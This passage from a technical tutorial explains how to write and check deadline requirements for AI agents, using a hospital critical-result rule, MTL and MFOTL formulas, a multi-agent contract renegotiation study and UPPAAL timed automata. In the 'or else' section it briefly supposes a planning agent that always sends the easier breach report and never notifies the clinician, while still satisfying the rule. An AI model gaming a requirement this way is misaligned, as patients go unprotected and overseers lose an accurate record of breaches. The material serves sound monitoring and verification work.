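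Someone may also have the power to change the obligation. An extension moves the deadline, a waiver releases the agent from a duty or from the consequences of being late, and a cancellation ends a duty that no longer has a reason, such as when a laboratory withdraws a faulty result. Article 73 doesn't give anyone the power to extend its periods. A requirement for an agent should specify which role can make each change and which event records it. Otherwise, the agent may interpret "take your time" in a customer's email as an extension.

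### A requirement record for the hospital's first rule

The answers to these questions fit in a short record, like the one below for the hospital's rule 1. The rule and the entries are invented, and another hospital could choose different entries.

| Field | Entry for rule 1 |
|---|---|
| Source | Hospital policy on critical results, version 1: "Notify the responsible clinician within 10 minutes of the result" |
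| Trigger | The laboratory system releases a critical result |
| Case | One clock per result number, even if one patient has several results |
| Who must act | The agent; a notification by laboratory staff also counts |
| Recipient | The clinician whom the duty roster lists for the patient when the message goes out |
| Discharge | The messaging system logs delivery to that clinician's device, with patient, test and value in the message |
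| Deadline | 10 minutes of elapsed time, at any hour of any day |
| Boundary | Delivery after exactly 10 minutes and 0 seconds is on time |
| Clock | UTC from the hospital's time server, to the second |
| Cancellation | The laboratory withdraws the result before delivery; a corrected critical result starts a new clock |
| Extension or waiver | Nobody |
| After the deadline | The duty to notify continues; the monitor records a breach; the agent reports the breach to the laboratory's duty manager within 60 minutes |

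The clock starts when the laboratory releases the result because the patient is at risk even before the agent receives it. If a connection failure delays the result by six minutes, the agent has only four left. The hospital can also store the time of receipt so it can later tell a slow agent from a slow connection.

A notification counts when it is delivered, not when it is sent, because nobody sees a message sent to a phone that is switched off. If no confirmation of delivery arrives, the agent still has time to try another channel. Rules 2 and 3 must use the same event. Suppose the agent sends the notification at minute 6 and the phone receives it at minute 8. If the agent counts from sending, it may escalate at minute 26, which breaks rule 3 because only 18 minutes have passed since delivery.

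The record makes the rule fairly easy to write as a formula in metric temporal logic (MTL), a formal language for describing the order of events and the time between them. A language model can help draft the record, but a person responsible for the policy should confirm each entry, because several entries are decisions that the original sentence does not contain, and the last one adds a new duty.

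### What it means to owe something by a deadline

That last entry concerns what an agent must do once it is late, a problem logicians have studied closely in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If the agent fails to notify the clinician by minute 10, the statement "the agent notifies the clinician by minute 10" is false, but the agent still had an obligation to do so.

Jan Broersen, Frank Dignum, Virginia Dignum and John-Jules Meyer captured this difference in *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (2004). They write ρ for what the agent must achieve and δ for the condition that marks the deadline. In the hospital, ρ is "the clinician has been notified" and δ is "ten minutes have passed since the result". A third statement, Viol, marks a violation.

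Their logic treats time as a tree. Each moment can branch into several possible futures, depending on what the agent and others do. The obligation to achieve ρ by δ, written O(ρ ≤ δ), holds at a given moment if, on every branch from that moment, Viol is true at every point where δ is true and ρ has not yet been true.

Consider three possible futures when a result arrives. In one, the agent notifies the clinician at minute 7, in another at minute 12, and in the last never. At minute 10, Viol is false on the first branch and true on the other two. The obligation holds at minute 0 all the same, because it requires only that each failure carry the marker. The same condition can be written in computation tree logic (CTL), a standard logic of branching time:

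O(ρ ≤ δ) = ¬E(¬ρ U (δ ∧ ¬ρ ∧ ¬Viol))

Here E means "on some branch", U means "until", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". In words, there is no branch on which ρ stays false until the deadline comes and nobody has marked a violation.

Under this definition, two obligations with the same deadline remain separate. If the agent must notify the clinician by minute 10 and write to the patient's file by minute 10, it may do one at minute 3 and the other at minute 8. Requiring it to do both at once would be stricter, so each action should have its own record.

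Unfortunately, anything certain to happen before the deadline also counts as obligatory. If the laboratory's computer always prints a copy within five minutes, the condition for "a copy exists by minute 10" holds on every branch, even though nobody required a copy. Broersen and colleagues recognised this problem, traced it to a definition based only on violation, and suggested adding conditions for success. This gives engineers a reason to record the source of each rule, because the formula alone can't show that anyone imposed it.

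A single marker also does not identify which duty the agent broke. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) therefore attaches each violation to a particular norm. Its definition of a duty requires that the deadline will eventually come, that no new violation of the norm occurs before then, and that a violation follows at the deadline if the agent has not acted. The second condition causes a problem when one norm covers every month's rent. A tenant does not yet owe June's rent as long as May's could still go unpaid, because missing May's payment would be a new violation before June's deadline. The solution is again to treat each month separately. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) similarly lets a report of a tax violation name both the tax rule and the year.

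### What remains after the deadline

Some obligations lapse at the deadline, as with the conference paper, while others persist, as with the traffic fine. The definition of O(ρ ≤ δ) places a marker at the deadline but does not specify whether the obligation persists, so further rules are needed to state what the agent must do next.

The choice depends on whether the late action still has value. A clinician can still treat the patient if the notification comes at minute 12, so rule 1 persists. An appointment reminder is useless once the appointment is over, so that duty should lapse. Article 73 has no clause ending the reporting duty on day 15, so a late report is presumably still due.

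*Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms* distinguishes an achievement obligation, which an agent fulfils by bringing something about once ("send the logs by Friday"), from a maintenance obligation, which requires a condition to hold throughout a period ("keep the logs until Friday"). An agent that deletes the logs on Wednesday immediately breaches the duty to keep them. On Friday, the duty to keep the logs ends, whereas an unmet duty to send them becomes a breach.

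A breach can also create a new duty, as when a late payer owes interest. In the hospital record, a breach requires the agent to report to the duty manager within 60 minutes. If the notification arrives at minute 12, the agent has discharged the original duty but still owes the report, which is due by minute 70.

The program therefore has to record the breach when it occurs. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms* discusses one definition under which a violation exists at any time after the deadline when the agent has still not acted. A monitor that applied this test without storing earlier results would find a violation at minute 11 but none at minute 13, after the notification had arrived. If it ran only at minute 13, it would miss the breach, and the duty manager would never get a report.

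### "Do this in time, or else"

A rule that combines the main duty and its remedy, such as "notify the clinician within 10 minutes, or else report to the duty manager by minute 70," is logically satisfied if either part is true. An agent that notifies the clinician at minute 7 satisfies it, but so does an agent that never notifies the clinician and sends the report by minute 70.

The sentence no longer expresses that the agent owed the notification. A monitor that checks only this sentence would give both runs the same verdict, so the hospital could not count its late notifications. The effect could be worse with an agent that plans ahead. If the report is easier to send, the agent could send it every time instead of the notification and still satisfy the requirement.

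Some rules offer a choice. A hotel guest who may cancel by Friday or pay for the room does nothing wrong by paying. In everyday language, "or else" can introduce either an option or a penalty, so whoever writes the specification has to find out which one the rule's author meant.

A logic with obligations and violation markers distinguishes the two. But an engineer may not need one, because a plain temporal formula can do much the same if the trace records breaches as events. The monitor writes an event such as "breach of rule 1, result 4711" if the deadline passes without a delivery. One formula requires the notification by minute 10, and another requires a report within 60 minutes of any breach event. The run with a timely notification satisfies both formulas. The run with only a report violates the first but satisfies the second, so the hospital can see that the agent broke the rule and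 then made the required report.

This solution is sound as long as everyone who uses the formulas treats a breach as a failure, because in the logic a breach is an event like any other. If an agent chooses its own actions, its instructions must also rank the two duties, so that it first tries to notify the clinician and does not treat the report as a substitute. The breach event must also be reliable, because the duty to report never begins without it. For the hospital, which has a few fixed rules and a monitor outside the language model, the plain approach seems sufficient. A special logic is more useful for reasoning about the obligations themselves, such as whether one duty follows from another.

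### Late delivery between trading agents

The deadlines so far have been fixed, but in business the parties often change them, sometimes after one party is already late. In *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built software that keeps a shared record of what companies owe each other while their agents negotiate. In one test, three language-model agents represented a buyer, a supplier and a logistics company in a simulated market, where time passes in steps called ticks.

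The buyer wanted 100 units for 47,000 yuan, and the agents settled on 75 units for the same total, with delivery by tick 65. They needed nine drafts, and the agreement took effect only at tick 64. Transport takes two ticks, so even a shipment sent immediately would have arrived late. The software had checked that the deadline was in the future, but not whether delivery by then was possible.

The first 20 units arrived at tick 72. The simulation then cut the supplier's capacity and closed the delivery route, so the companies had to renegotiate. At tick 94 they adopted a new agreement that used another route, added an extra freight fee of 1,500 yuan and set new deadlines 15 ticks later, at tick 109. The buyer also formally waived the lateness of the first delivery.

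| Obligation | Deadline | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original delivery | Tick 65 | The first 20 units arrived at tick 72 | Late; the buyer waived the lateness at tick 94 |
| Delivery of all 75 units | Tick 109 | The remaining 55 units arrived at tick 100 | On time |
| Payment for the goods | Tick 109 | The buyer paid at tick 97 | On time |
| Freight fee | Tick 109 | The buyer paid at tick 103 | On time |

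After the waiver, the record still shows that the first delivery was seven ticks late under the original agreement and that the buyer released the supplier from the consequences. If the software had replaced the deadline of 65 with 109, that delivery would have appeared 37 ticks early, and the record would no longer show the lateness or the waiver.

A requirement should specify which timestamp counts. In the freight fee case, the buyer paid at tick 103, but the system did not register the payment until tick 115, six ticks after the deadline. The software counted the payment as on time because the deadline applied to the time of payment. A monitor that compared the registration time with the deadline would have wrongly reported a breach.

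When companies replace an agreement, Wang, Liu and colleagues' software requires a decision about every obligation still open under the old one, including those not yet due, such as a payment that depends on a later inspection. The basic options are to carry the obligation over unchanged, close it as fulfilled, excuse it under an exception in the agreement, record a breach, or waive it. If the amount, the parties or other terms change, the old obligation is closed with reasons and linked to a new one. In the test, the 20 units already delivered counted once towards the new total of 75.

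The parties can also agree on extensions in advance. In one of the study's examples, a clause allows two extra days after a confirmed transport disruption. The software would check who is asking, whether the disruption qualifies, and how often the clause may be used, so that a repeated message can't extend the deadline twice. Neither silence nor an unfinished negotiation suspends a deadline. The old obligations stay in force until all the required companies have confirmed the new agreement. The experiments did not test these clauses separately.

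The trading run passed all 68 of the study's checks. However, it was a single run on a case the researchers already knew, and they stopped development after it succeeded. It shows that agents can complete such a renegotiation but doesn't show how often they do. In a larger comparison, with a different model and far fewer decisions per run, two versions of the software each reached a correct result in about 11% of 477 cases, and no renegotiated agreement took effect in either version.

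The evidence is better for taking the list of open obligations from the record rather than from an agent's proposal. In 50 cases designed to tempt agents into leaving something out, 37 ended correctly with this safeguard and 16 without it. It made no difference in 50 ordinary cases. A related safeguard for duties that depend on a later event did worse. Of 50 difficult cases, one ended correctly with it and ten without it. The logs weren't detailed enough to explain why.

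The buyer could waive the delay because the supplier owed the delivery to the buyer. The hospital's deadlines protect the patient, so a clinician busy in surgery cannot waive them. If the clinician replies "give me ten more minutes", the agent should store the message and keep the original deadline. The record of rule 2 should specify whether that reply counts as an acknowledgement.

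## Writing the requirement in metric temporal logic

The requirement record defines what the hospital means by rule 1, but software can't evaluate a table of English phrases. If the same requirement is written as a formula in metric temporal logic (MTL), a program can check whether the formula is true of a given trace. The computer scientist Ron Koymans introduced MTL in 1990 for describing real-time systems. Temporal logic already had operators for "always" and "eventually". Koymans added a measure of the time between two moments, so that "eventually" could become "within ten minutes".

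Many tools for AI agents leave out that measure. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and check what agents do, names six tools that use linear temporal logic (LTL), which covers only the order of events. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (Ho, Krishna and Madnani, 2026) gives two traces of a scheduler that no LTL formula can tell apart, even though the first job takes 3.5 time units in one trace and 12.5 in the other, well past its deadline.

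### Traces and operators

In MTL, a trace is a list of entries, each with a timestamp and one or more events. Timestamps never decrease. A formula is true or false at a particular entry, and a trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first entry. The simplest formula is the name of an event, so "notify" is true at any entry that contains a notification. The usual connectives are ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then). The temporal operators connect an entry with those before or after it. The table uses ten minutes as an example.

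| Operator | Name | When it is true at an entry |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | Always | φ is true at this entry and every later one |
| F≤10 φ | Eventually within 10 | φ is true at this entry or at a later one, at most 10 minutes away |
| P≤10 φ | Once within the past 10 | φ is true at this entry or at an earlier one, at most 10 minutes back |
| φ U≤10 ψ | Until | ψ is true at some entry at most 10 minutes ahead, and φ is true at every entry before that one, starting with this one |
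| φ S≤10 ψ | Since | ψ was true at some entry at most 10 minutes back, and φ has been true at every entry after that one, including this one |

"Until" is the basic operator for the future. Let tᵢ be the timestamp of entry i, and let I be the permitted interval. The formula φ U ψ with interval I is true at entry i if there is an entry j ≥ i such that ψ is true at j, tⱼ − tᵢ lies in I, and φ is true at every entry k with i ≤ k < j. "Eventually ψ" is the special case in which φ is always true, and "always φ" means that "eventually ¬φ" is false.

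Amara and colleagues give examples with the formula b U2–5 c, which requires c between 2 and 5 time units ahead, with only b until then. If b occurs at time 2 and c at time 3, the formula is false at the first entry because c comes too early. If b occurs at 3, a at 4 and c at 7, c comes at the right time but a interrupts the sequence. If a occurs at 3, b at 4 and c at 7, the formula is false under the definition above because the first entry contains a instead of b. It is true under the strict version of the operator used in many papers, which ignores the current entry. Anyone who moves a formula between tools should check which version each tool uses.

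The numbers in formulas are normally whole, so the time unit must be small enough to express every deadline without fractions. Ho and colleagues suggest multiplying all timestamps by two if a system needs half units. A hospital that measures its deadlines to the second can count in seconds and write a 10-minute deadline as 600.

These definitions mention only entries, so a formula has no truth value between them. Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues (2017), in *Timed Temporal Logics*, contrast this with a continuous interpretation, in which a formula is true or false at every instant. In their example, a system starts in state a at time 0 and enters state c at time 3.2. The statement "at some later moment, at most 2 time units from now, c is still to come" is true at time 0 in the continuous interpretation, because time 1 is such a moment. It is false if only entries count, because the only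 later entry, at 3.2, is more than 2 time units away. Agents' logs consist of separate entries, so the formulas below use the entry-based interpretation.

### A formula for each form of requirement

Each of the five forms of timing requirement has a standard formula. In the table, d is a deadline, m a minimum delay, a and b the ends of a window, v a validity period and p the longest permitted gap.

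| Form | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Respond by a deadline | G(trigger → F≤d discharge) | G(complaint → F≤2 answer), in days |
| Wait a minimum time | G(action → ¬P<m trigger) | G(refund → ¬P<24 request), in hours |
| Act inside a window | G(trigger → (¬action) Ua–b action) | G(start → (¬test) U42–56 test), in days |
| Do not use something that has expired | G(use → P<v grant) | G(share → P<24 consent), in hours |
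| Repeat at intervals | G(action → F1–p action) | G(backup → F1–24 backup), in hours |

The formula F42–56 test would require a blood test six to eight weeks after treatment starts, but would also accept an additional test in week two. The "until" in the table requires the first test to fall between weeks six and eight.

The formula for repetition starts its interval at 1 because F≤24 would count each backup as its own successor. The same problem affects a minimum time between two doses of a painkiller. With time in minutes, ¬P<240 dose would be false at every dose because it would count the current dose, which is zero minutes old. The hospital can write ¬P1–239 dose instead. The first action needs a separate requirement because a formula for repetition is true even if the series never begins.

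A monthly mortgage payment needs a different formula because months vary in length. If the software records the start and end of each month as events, the rule becomes G(month_starts → (¬month_ends) U payment), which contains no numeric time bound. The "since" operator, S, is useful when someone can withdraw a permission. For example, G(share → (¬withdraw) S<24 consent) allows sharing only if consent was given less than 24 hours earlier and has not been withdrawn since.

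A minimum delay is also commonly written as G(action → P≥m trigger), which requires a trigger at least m time units before the action instead of forbidding a more recent one. *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) uses both formulas for a centre that collects personal data. Nobody may access data unless the centre collected some at least 360 hours (15 days) ago, and nobody may update data if the centre collected or updated it in the past 168 hours (a week).

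The two formulas differ when the trigger occurs more than once. Suppose the hospital agent notifies the clinician at minute 1 and sends a reminder at minute 12. If rule 3 forbids escalation within 20 minutes of any notification, the reminder delays the earliest escalation from minute 21 to minute 32. If the rule instead requires that some notification occurred at least 20 minutes ago, the agent can still escalate at minute 21. The second version also prevents an agent from escalating a result without notifying anyone first.

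### The four hospital rules on one trace

Suppose the laboratory releases a critical result at minute 0. The agent's notification reaches the clinician at minute 1, and the clinician acknowledges it at minute 22. The agent never escalates, and the log continues to minute 60.

| Rule | Formula, in minutes | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G(result → F≤10 notify) | 1 − 0 = 1 | Met |
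| 2 | G(notify → (F≤20 ack ∨ F20–25 escalate)) | 22 − 1 = 21, and no escalation | Broken |
| 3 | G(escalate → ¬P<20 notify) | No escalation to check | Met |
| 4 | G(result → F≤45 ack) | 22 − 0 = 22 | Met |

The acknowledgement came one minute too late for rule 2, so the agent had to escalate between minutes 21 and 26. It didn't, although a clinician had already responded by then. Whether that should count as a breach is a decision for the rule's author. If a late acknowledgement should remove the need to escalate, the formula becomes:

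G(notify → F≤25 (ack ∨ escalate))

The trace satisfies this version because the acknowledgement came 21 minutes after the notification. Rule 3 still prevents the agent from escalating in the first 20 minutes.

The choice also affects when the agent should call the senior. Under the original formula, nothing after minute 21 can remove the duty to call, so the agent may as well call immediately. Under the alternative, the agent has a reason to wait until minute 26 in case the clinician responds, and if no response comes, the patient has waited five minutes longer. Neither formula forbids a call after an acknowledgement. If the hospital wants to prevent such calls, it needs another rule, G(escalate → ¬P ack), but that rule conflicts with the original formula whenever a late acknowledgement arrives before the agent has escalated.

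Rule 2 starts from the notification because the end of the 20 minutes is not an event. An engineer might instead write G(((¬ack) S≥20 notify) → F≤5 escalate), which requires the agent to escalate within five minutes if at least 20 minutes have passed since a notification without an acknowledgement. If nobody acknowledges and the next entry comes at minute 40, this formula first applies at minute 40 and sets the deadline at minute 45, while the version in the table keeps it at minute 26.

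A formula can include a cancellation as an alternative to the required action. Under the requirement record for rule 1, the duty ends if the laboratory withdraws the result before delivery, so the formula is G(result → F≤10 (notify ∨ withdraw)). The duty to report a breach, also in the record, becomes a separate formula, G(breach → F≤60 report).

Each formula gives a yes or no for one run, but doesn't show how close the agent came to missing the deadline. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes signal temporal logic, a relative of MTL for continuous measurements, which can also measure how far a requirement is from being broken. The survey also describes safety as probabilistic for language-model agents, because their behaviour varies. If the hospital wants 99% of notifications to arrive on time, it has to evaluate rule 1 for each result and count how often it holds.

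### One clock for each result

The formulas above work for a single result but fail when there are two. Suppose the laboratory releases result A at minute 0 and result B at minute 3, and the agent notifies a clinician about A at minute 6. Rule 1 requires a notification within ten minutes of each result. The notification about A falls within ten minutes of both results, so the formula is true even though nobody has been told about B.

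Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) solves this problem by adding variables. With r for the result number and ∀ for "for every", rule 1 becomes:

G ∀r (result(r) → F≤10 notify(r))

This formula is false for the trace because no notification about B follows by minute 13. The other three rules need the same variable. Without it, the hospital would need a separate formula for each result, and it can't write those in advance because it doesn't know which results will come.

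Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, which presents an enforcement tool called WhyEnf, use three variables to express the right to erasure in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. With time in days, their formula is:

G ∀c,d,u (deletion_request(c,d,u) → F≤30 delete(c,d,u))

If user u asks a company to delete item d in category c, the company must delete it within 30 days. All three variables have to match, so deleting a different item, or the same item for another user, doesn't fulfil the request.

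Sometimes only part of an event should match. In the 15-day rule of Feng and colleagues, an access and the earlier collection must concern the same data identifier, but the stored value may differ. For the hospital's rule 4, any clinician's acknowledgement counts, so the formula requires F≤45 ∃c ack(r,c), where ∃c means "for some clinician c". The agent's log must then link each acknowledgement to a result. If a clinician with two open notifications replies only "OK", someone has to decide which notification the reply covers.

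The position of a condition also matters. The requirement record says that the notification must go to the clinician on the duty roster when the message goes out. Assuming the software records the current roster with every entry, the formula is:

G ∀r (result(r) → F≤10 ∃c (notify(r,c) ∧ responsible(r,c)))

The condition "responsible" is inside the "eventually", so it applies at the time of the notification. If it were before the arrow, the formula would use the roster at the time of the result, and an agent could satisfy the formula by notifying someone whose shift had just ended.

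### Acting in time and acting only in time

The English phrase "within ten minutes of the result" can lead to two very different formulas:

- Future form: G ∀r (result(r) → F≤10 notify(r))
- Past form: G ∀r (notify(r) → P≤10 result(r))

The future form requires a notification after every result, while the past form requires a recent result before every notification. If the agent notifies the clinician at minute 7, both are true. If it never notifies the clinician, the future form is false but the past form is true, because there is no notification to check.

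Hublet and colleagues distinguish provisions, which depend only on the past and present, from obligations, which also depend on the future. Provisions suit a gate, meaning an enforcer that checks each proposed action before it happens, because the trace already contains all the information the check requires. But writing a deadline as a provision can cause harm. If the agent is ready to notify the clinician only at minute 12, the gate blocks the message because the result is more than ten minutes old, and the clinician never hears about it.

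A clause from a study of medical evacuation shows the same problem. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, put a gate in front of an agent that requests rescue flights in simulated missions. The policy requires that "urgent casualties are to be evacuated within the hour". The corresponding part of their launch rule, with time in minutes and m for the mission, amounts to:

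G ∀m ((launch(m) ∧ urgent(m)) → P≤60 casualty(m))

An aircraft may leave for an urgent case only if the log contains a casualty record from the past 60 minutes. A direct translation of the policy would be G ∀m ((casualty(m) ∧ urgent(m)) → F≤60 evacuated(m)). The table compares the rule and the formula for a casualty recorded at 13:00, assuming the flight meets all other conditions.

| What happens | Policy: evacuated within 60 minutes | Clause: casualty record from the past 60 minutes |
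|---|---|---|
| Launch at 13:20, evacuation complete at 13:50 | Met | Gate allows the launch |
| Launch at 13:55, evacuation complete at 14:25 | Broken | Gate allows the launch |
| Agent requests a launch at 14:10 | Already broken | Gate blocks the launch |
| Agent never requests a launch | Broken | Met |

In the last two cases, the casualty is still waiting. The clause stops a late rescue but has no effect on an agent that does nothing. Kekatos and colleagues call this part of the rule "a genuine mission deadline", but it works as an expiry rule for the casualty record. Such a rule could be useful, since a crew should not fly into danger on old information. If that is its purpose, a newer record should make the launch possible again, and the clause allows this. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that none of their clauses is an obligation about the future, and that their framework can't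 currently express a requirement such as getting a casualty to a surgical facility.

For prohibitions, the direction makes no difference. Rule 3 can start from the escalation, G(escalate → ¬P<20 notify), or from the notification, G(notify → ¬F<20 escalate). Both forbid an escalation less than 20 minutes after a notification. The direction matters only when a rule requires something to happen, because each direction then requires a different event.

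Past operators can still express a deadline if the formula checks for a missing action:

G ∀r ¬((¬notify(r)) S>10 result(r))

This means that no result may be more than ten minutes old unless a notification has followed it. The formula detects a missed deadline only if the trace has an entry soon after the deadline. If the first entry after minute 10 is the late notification at minute 12, the formula stays true and the breach goes unnoticed. Recording a clock tick every minute would reveal the breach at minute 11.

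### Deadlines that depend on data

The intervals in MTL and MFOTL are constants, but some deadlines depend on the situation. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studies an emergency vehicle that asks a traffic light for right of way. A roadside computer must decide before the vehicle arrives, so the time available is at most the distance divided by the speed. In the study, that ranges from about 0.65 seconds (20 metres at 110 km/h) to 10.8 seconds (150 metres at 50 km/h). A constant deadline of 0.65 seconds would reject many decisions made in time, and one of 10.8 seconds would accept decisions made after the vehicle had passed.

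Nikou and colleagues therefore calculate the deadline outside the logic. When the vehicle sends its request, the software adds the available time to the time of the request and stores the deadline in the event. The check then only has to compare the time of the decision with the stored deadline. This detects late decisions but not missing ones. To detect missing decisions, the software can record an event when the deadline arrives, and a formula can require that a decision came before that event: G ∀r (deadline_reached(r) → P decision(r)).

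The same method works for calendar deadlines, whose length can depend on weekends and public holidays. Ordinary code can calculate the date and store it in the event. If there are only a few fixed limits, as in Article 73 of the AI Act, an engineer might prefer a separate formula for each type of incident, but each formula would still need the calculated date.

Cranefield's logic in *A rule language for modelling and monitoring social expectations in multi-agent systems* has more flexible intervals, whose limits can be calendar dates or variables that store the time of an earlier moment. In one example, a customer has a week from the date of an offer to pay for a market report, and the seller must then send a report every week for 52 weeks unless the customer cancels. The logic can round a time down to the start of the week, so each report can have its own calendar week. However, a variable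 in an interval can only hold a stored time, not a distance or speed from an event, so the traffic light's deadline would still need a calculation outside the formula.

The traffic light study also shows how a deadline can interact with an expiry rule. The roadside computer may grant the request only if a recent check found that nobody had tampered with its software. These checks run every two seconds by default. Nikou and colleagues set the maximum age of the check equal to the time available for the decision. Suppose the vehicle is 4.5 seconds away and the decision takes five seconds. The latest check took place before the request, so it is older than the 4.5-second limit when the decision comes. The decision is both late and based on an expired check, but the software reports only the expiry.

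The study evaluated 60 combinations of distance, speed and age of the check, using 50 measured response times. In 46 combinations, at least 95% of the response times met all the conditions. All 14 failures counted as expired checks and none as late decisions, which follows from the chosen limits. An engineer who saw only those labels might conclude that response time never matters. To make late decisions visible, the maximum age must be longer than the time available, or the software must report every condition that fails. Checking every half second raised the number of successful combinations to 54, while checking every ten seconds reduced it to 24.

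### Exact times and contradictory rules

Before deploying an agent, developers may want to know whether it can follow all its rules at once. A set of formulas is satisfiable if at least one trace makes them all true. Feng and colleagues give an example of an unsatisfiable set, in which one formula forbids access to data until 360 hours after its collection and another requires access to a certain item within the first 359 hours. The log starts at hour 0, so no trace can satisfy both.

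Satisfiability for MTL as a whole is undecidable over infinite traces, which means that no program can give the right answer for every formula. The difficulty comes from exact times, as in G(p → F=5 q), which requires every p to have a q exactly five time units later. Bouyer and colleagues explain that any number of events can fit into one unit of time, so the events in one unit can represent the contents of a computer's memory. Formulas with exact times can require the next unit to contain the same pattern, apart from the changes made by one step of a program. A general test for satisfiability could then determine whether any given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

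Alur, Feder and Henzinger, in *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality*, showed that forbidding intervals that consist of a single instant removes the difficulty. Instead of "exactly 5", a formula can say "more than 4.9 and less than 5.1", or use an even narrower range. The restricted logic is called metric interval temporal logic (MITL), and a program can always determine whether an MITL formula is satisfiable. The memory the program needs can grow exponentially with the size of the formula, but it grows only polynomially if every interval starts at zero or has no upper end.

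In an earlier approach, Alur and Henzinger kept exact numbers but measured time in ticks of a digital clock. This also makes several such logics decidable, but "exactly 5 ticks" can mean anything from just over 4 to just under 6 time units. If an agent's log records times in whole seconds, "exactly 20 minutes" is already imprecise in the same way.

Another option is to allow only finite traces. Satisfiability is then decidable for MTL without past operators, even with exact times, according to *A Simple Obligation to Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Srivathsan and Vishwanath, 2026). But the worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials, so the result offers no practical guarantee for large formulas.

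For MITL, Srivathsan and Vishwanath propose a method that tracks open duties much as a person would. For each "until" or "eventually", it stores the formula, the time since the duty began, and a guess of how long the duty will take to fulfil. The elapsed time rises as the guessed time falls, and the required event must happen when the guessed time reaches zero. New triggers could create an unlimited number of duties, but in MITL the method can merge or remove redundant ones, so the list stays within a fixed limit.

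None of the hospital's formulas requires an exact time, so without variables they all belong to MITL with past operators. Only the window F20–25 in rule 2 falls outside the simpler group of intervals. Because rule 3 forbids an earlier escalation, the hospital can write F≤25 instead without changing what the four rules require together. If it also writes rule 3 in its future form, all the intervals start at zero.

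Variables make satisfiability undecidable for MFOTL in general, even without exact times. If each result has its own events and nothing that happens to one affects another, the hospital can check the rules for a single result without variables. Checking one result is no longer enough if, for example, two results need the same on-call senior at the same time.

For rules that need variables, Feng and colleagues search only traces with a limited number of events. They translate the formulas for Z3, an existing logic solver, and look for a trace that follows all the requirements but breaks a given law. In their example, the centre's requirements were meant to prevent access to outdated health data. The search found that the requirements limited updates but let the centre collect the same data again at any time, after which someone could access the old value. A further rule against collecting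 data twice closed this loophole. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out a violation in a longer trace, so the developers must choose a limit that covers the cases they care about.

Despite undecidability, a program can evaluate a formula on a recorded trace, even if the formula requires an exact time. The trace is finite and its timestamps are known, so the program can compare them directly. The hospital could therefore use a rule such as "repeat the test exactly 60 minutes later" in a monitor. However, even a punctual agent would break this rule if the log recorded the test one second late, so "between 55 and 65 minutes later" is usually better.

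## Checking with timed automata that the deadlines can be met

The hospital's four rules are all satisfied if the agent notifies the clinician, the clinician acknowledges, and nothing more happens. But an agent can also reach a situation where it can't avoid breaking a rule, perhaps because nobody answered or because of something it did earlier. To find such situations before deployment, engineers can build a timed automaton that describes what the agent and the people around it might do. A program called a model checker then searches all the automaton's possible runs.

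### Clocks, guards and invariants

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from one state to another when events occur. In *A theory of timed automata*, Alur and Dill (1994) added clocks to it. They compare these clocks to stopwatches that can start at different moments but all run at the same speed. A step between states can reset a clock to zero. It can also have a guard, a condition on the clock readings that must hold when the automaton takes the step. Because each clock has its own starting moment, one automaton can time overlapping requirements, such as the hospital's rules 2 and 4.

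The model checker UPPAAL adds invariants, which are conditions that must hold for as long as an automaton stays in a given state (UPPAAL calls states "locations"). *A Tutorial on Uppaal 4.0* (Behrmann, David and Larsen, 2006) shows how invariants differ from guards, using a clock x and a single repeating step. With the guard x ≥ 2 and the invariant x ≤ 3, the step always happens between 2 and 3 time units after the last reset. With the guard 2 ≤ x ≤ 3 and no invariant, x can also pass 3, after which the automaton can never take the step.

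A minimum delay becomes a guard, which only permits a step, while a deadline becomes an invariant, which requires the automaton to leave its current location in time.

### The automaton for one laboratory result

The hospital case needs three clocks, which count the minutes since the result (r), the notification (n), and the escalation to the senior (s).

| Location | Invariant | Step | Guard | Clock reset | Next location |
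|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | None | A critical result arrives | None | r | Notifying |
| Notifying | r ≤ 10 | The notification reaches the clinician | None | n | Waiting |
| Waiting | n ≤ 25 | The clinician acknowledges | n ≤ 20 | None | Ready |
| Waiting | n ≤ 25 | The agent escalates | n ≥ 20 | s | Escalated |
| Escalated | s ≤ 10 | The senior acknowledges | None | None | Ready |

The invariant of Notifying expresses rule 1, the invariant of Waiting expresses the deadline in rule 2, and the guard on the escalation expresses rule 3. Two simplifications keep the automaton small. It handles one result at a time, and it assumes that the clinician either acknowledges within 20 minutes or not at all.

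The invariant s ≤ 10 is an assumption, not a hospital rule. It says that the on-call senior always responds within ten minutes, which may be optimistic when several results are waiting for the same person. Rule 4 is missing from the table because it is the requirement being checked. If r ≤ 45 were an invariant, the automaton would have no runs that break rule 4, and the check would always succeed.

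An invariant only excludes runs from the analysis. It doesn't affect what happens in the hospital, so software or a person has to make sure the excluded runs can't happen there.

### Regions and zones

A clock can show infinitely many values, so a program can't try them one by one. Alur and Dill solved this by grouping clock readings into regions. Two sets of readings belong to the same region if every clock has the same whole-number part, the same clocks are exactly on a whole number, and the others will reach their next whole number in the same order. For example, if clock r shows 7.3 and clock n shows 2.6, n will reach 3 before r reaches 8. The same is true if they show 7.1 and 2.9, so both pairs of readings belong to the same region and allow the same sequences of steps. If they show 7.8 and 2.6, r will reach 8 before n reaches 3, so those readings belong to a different region.

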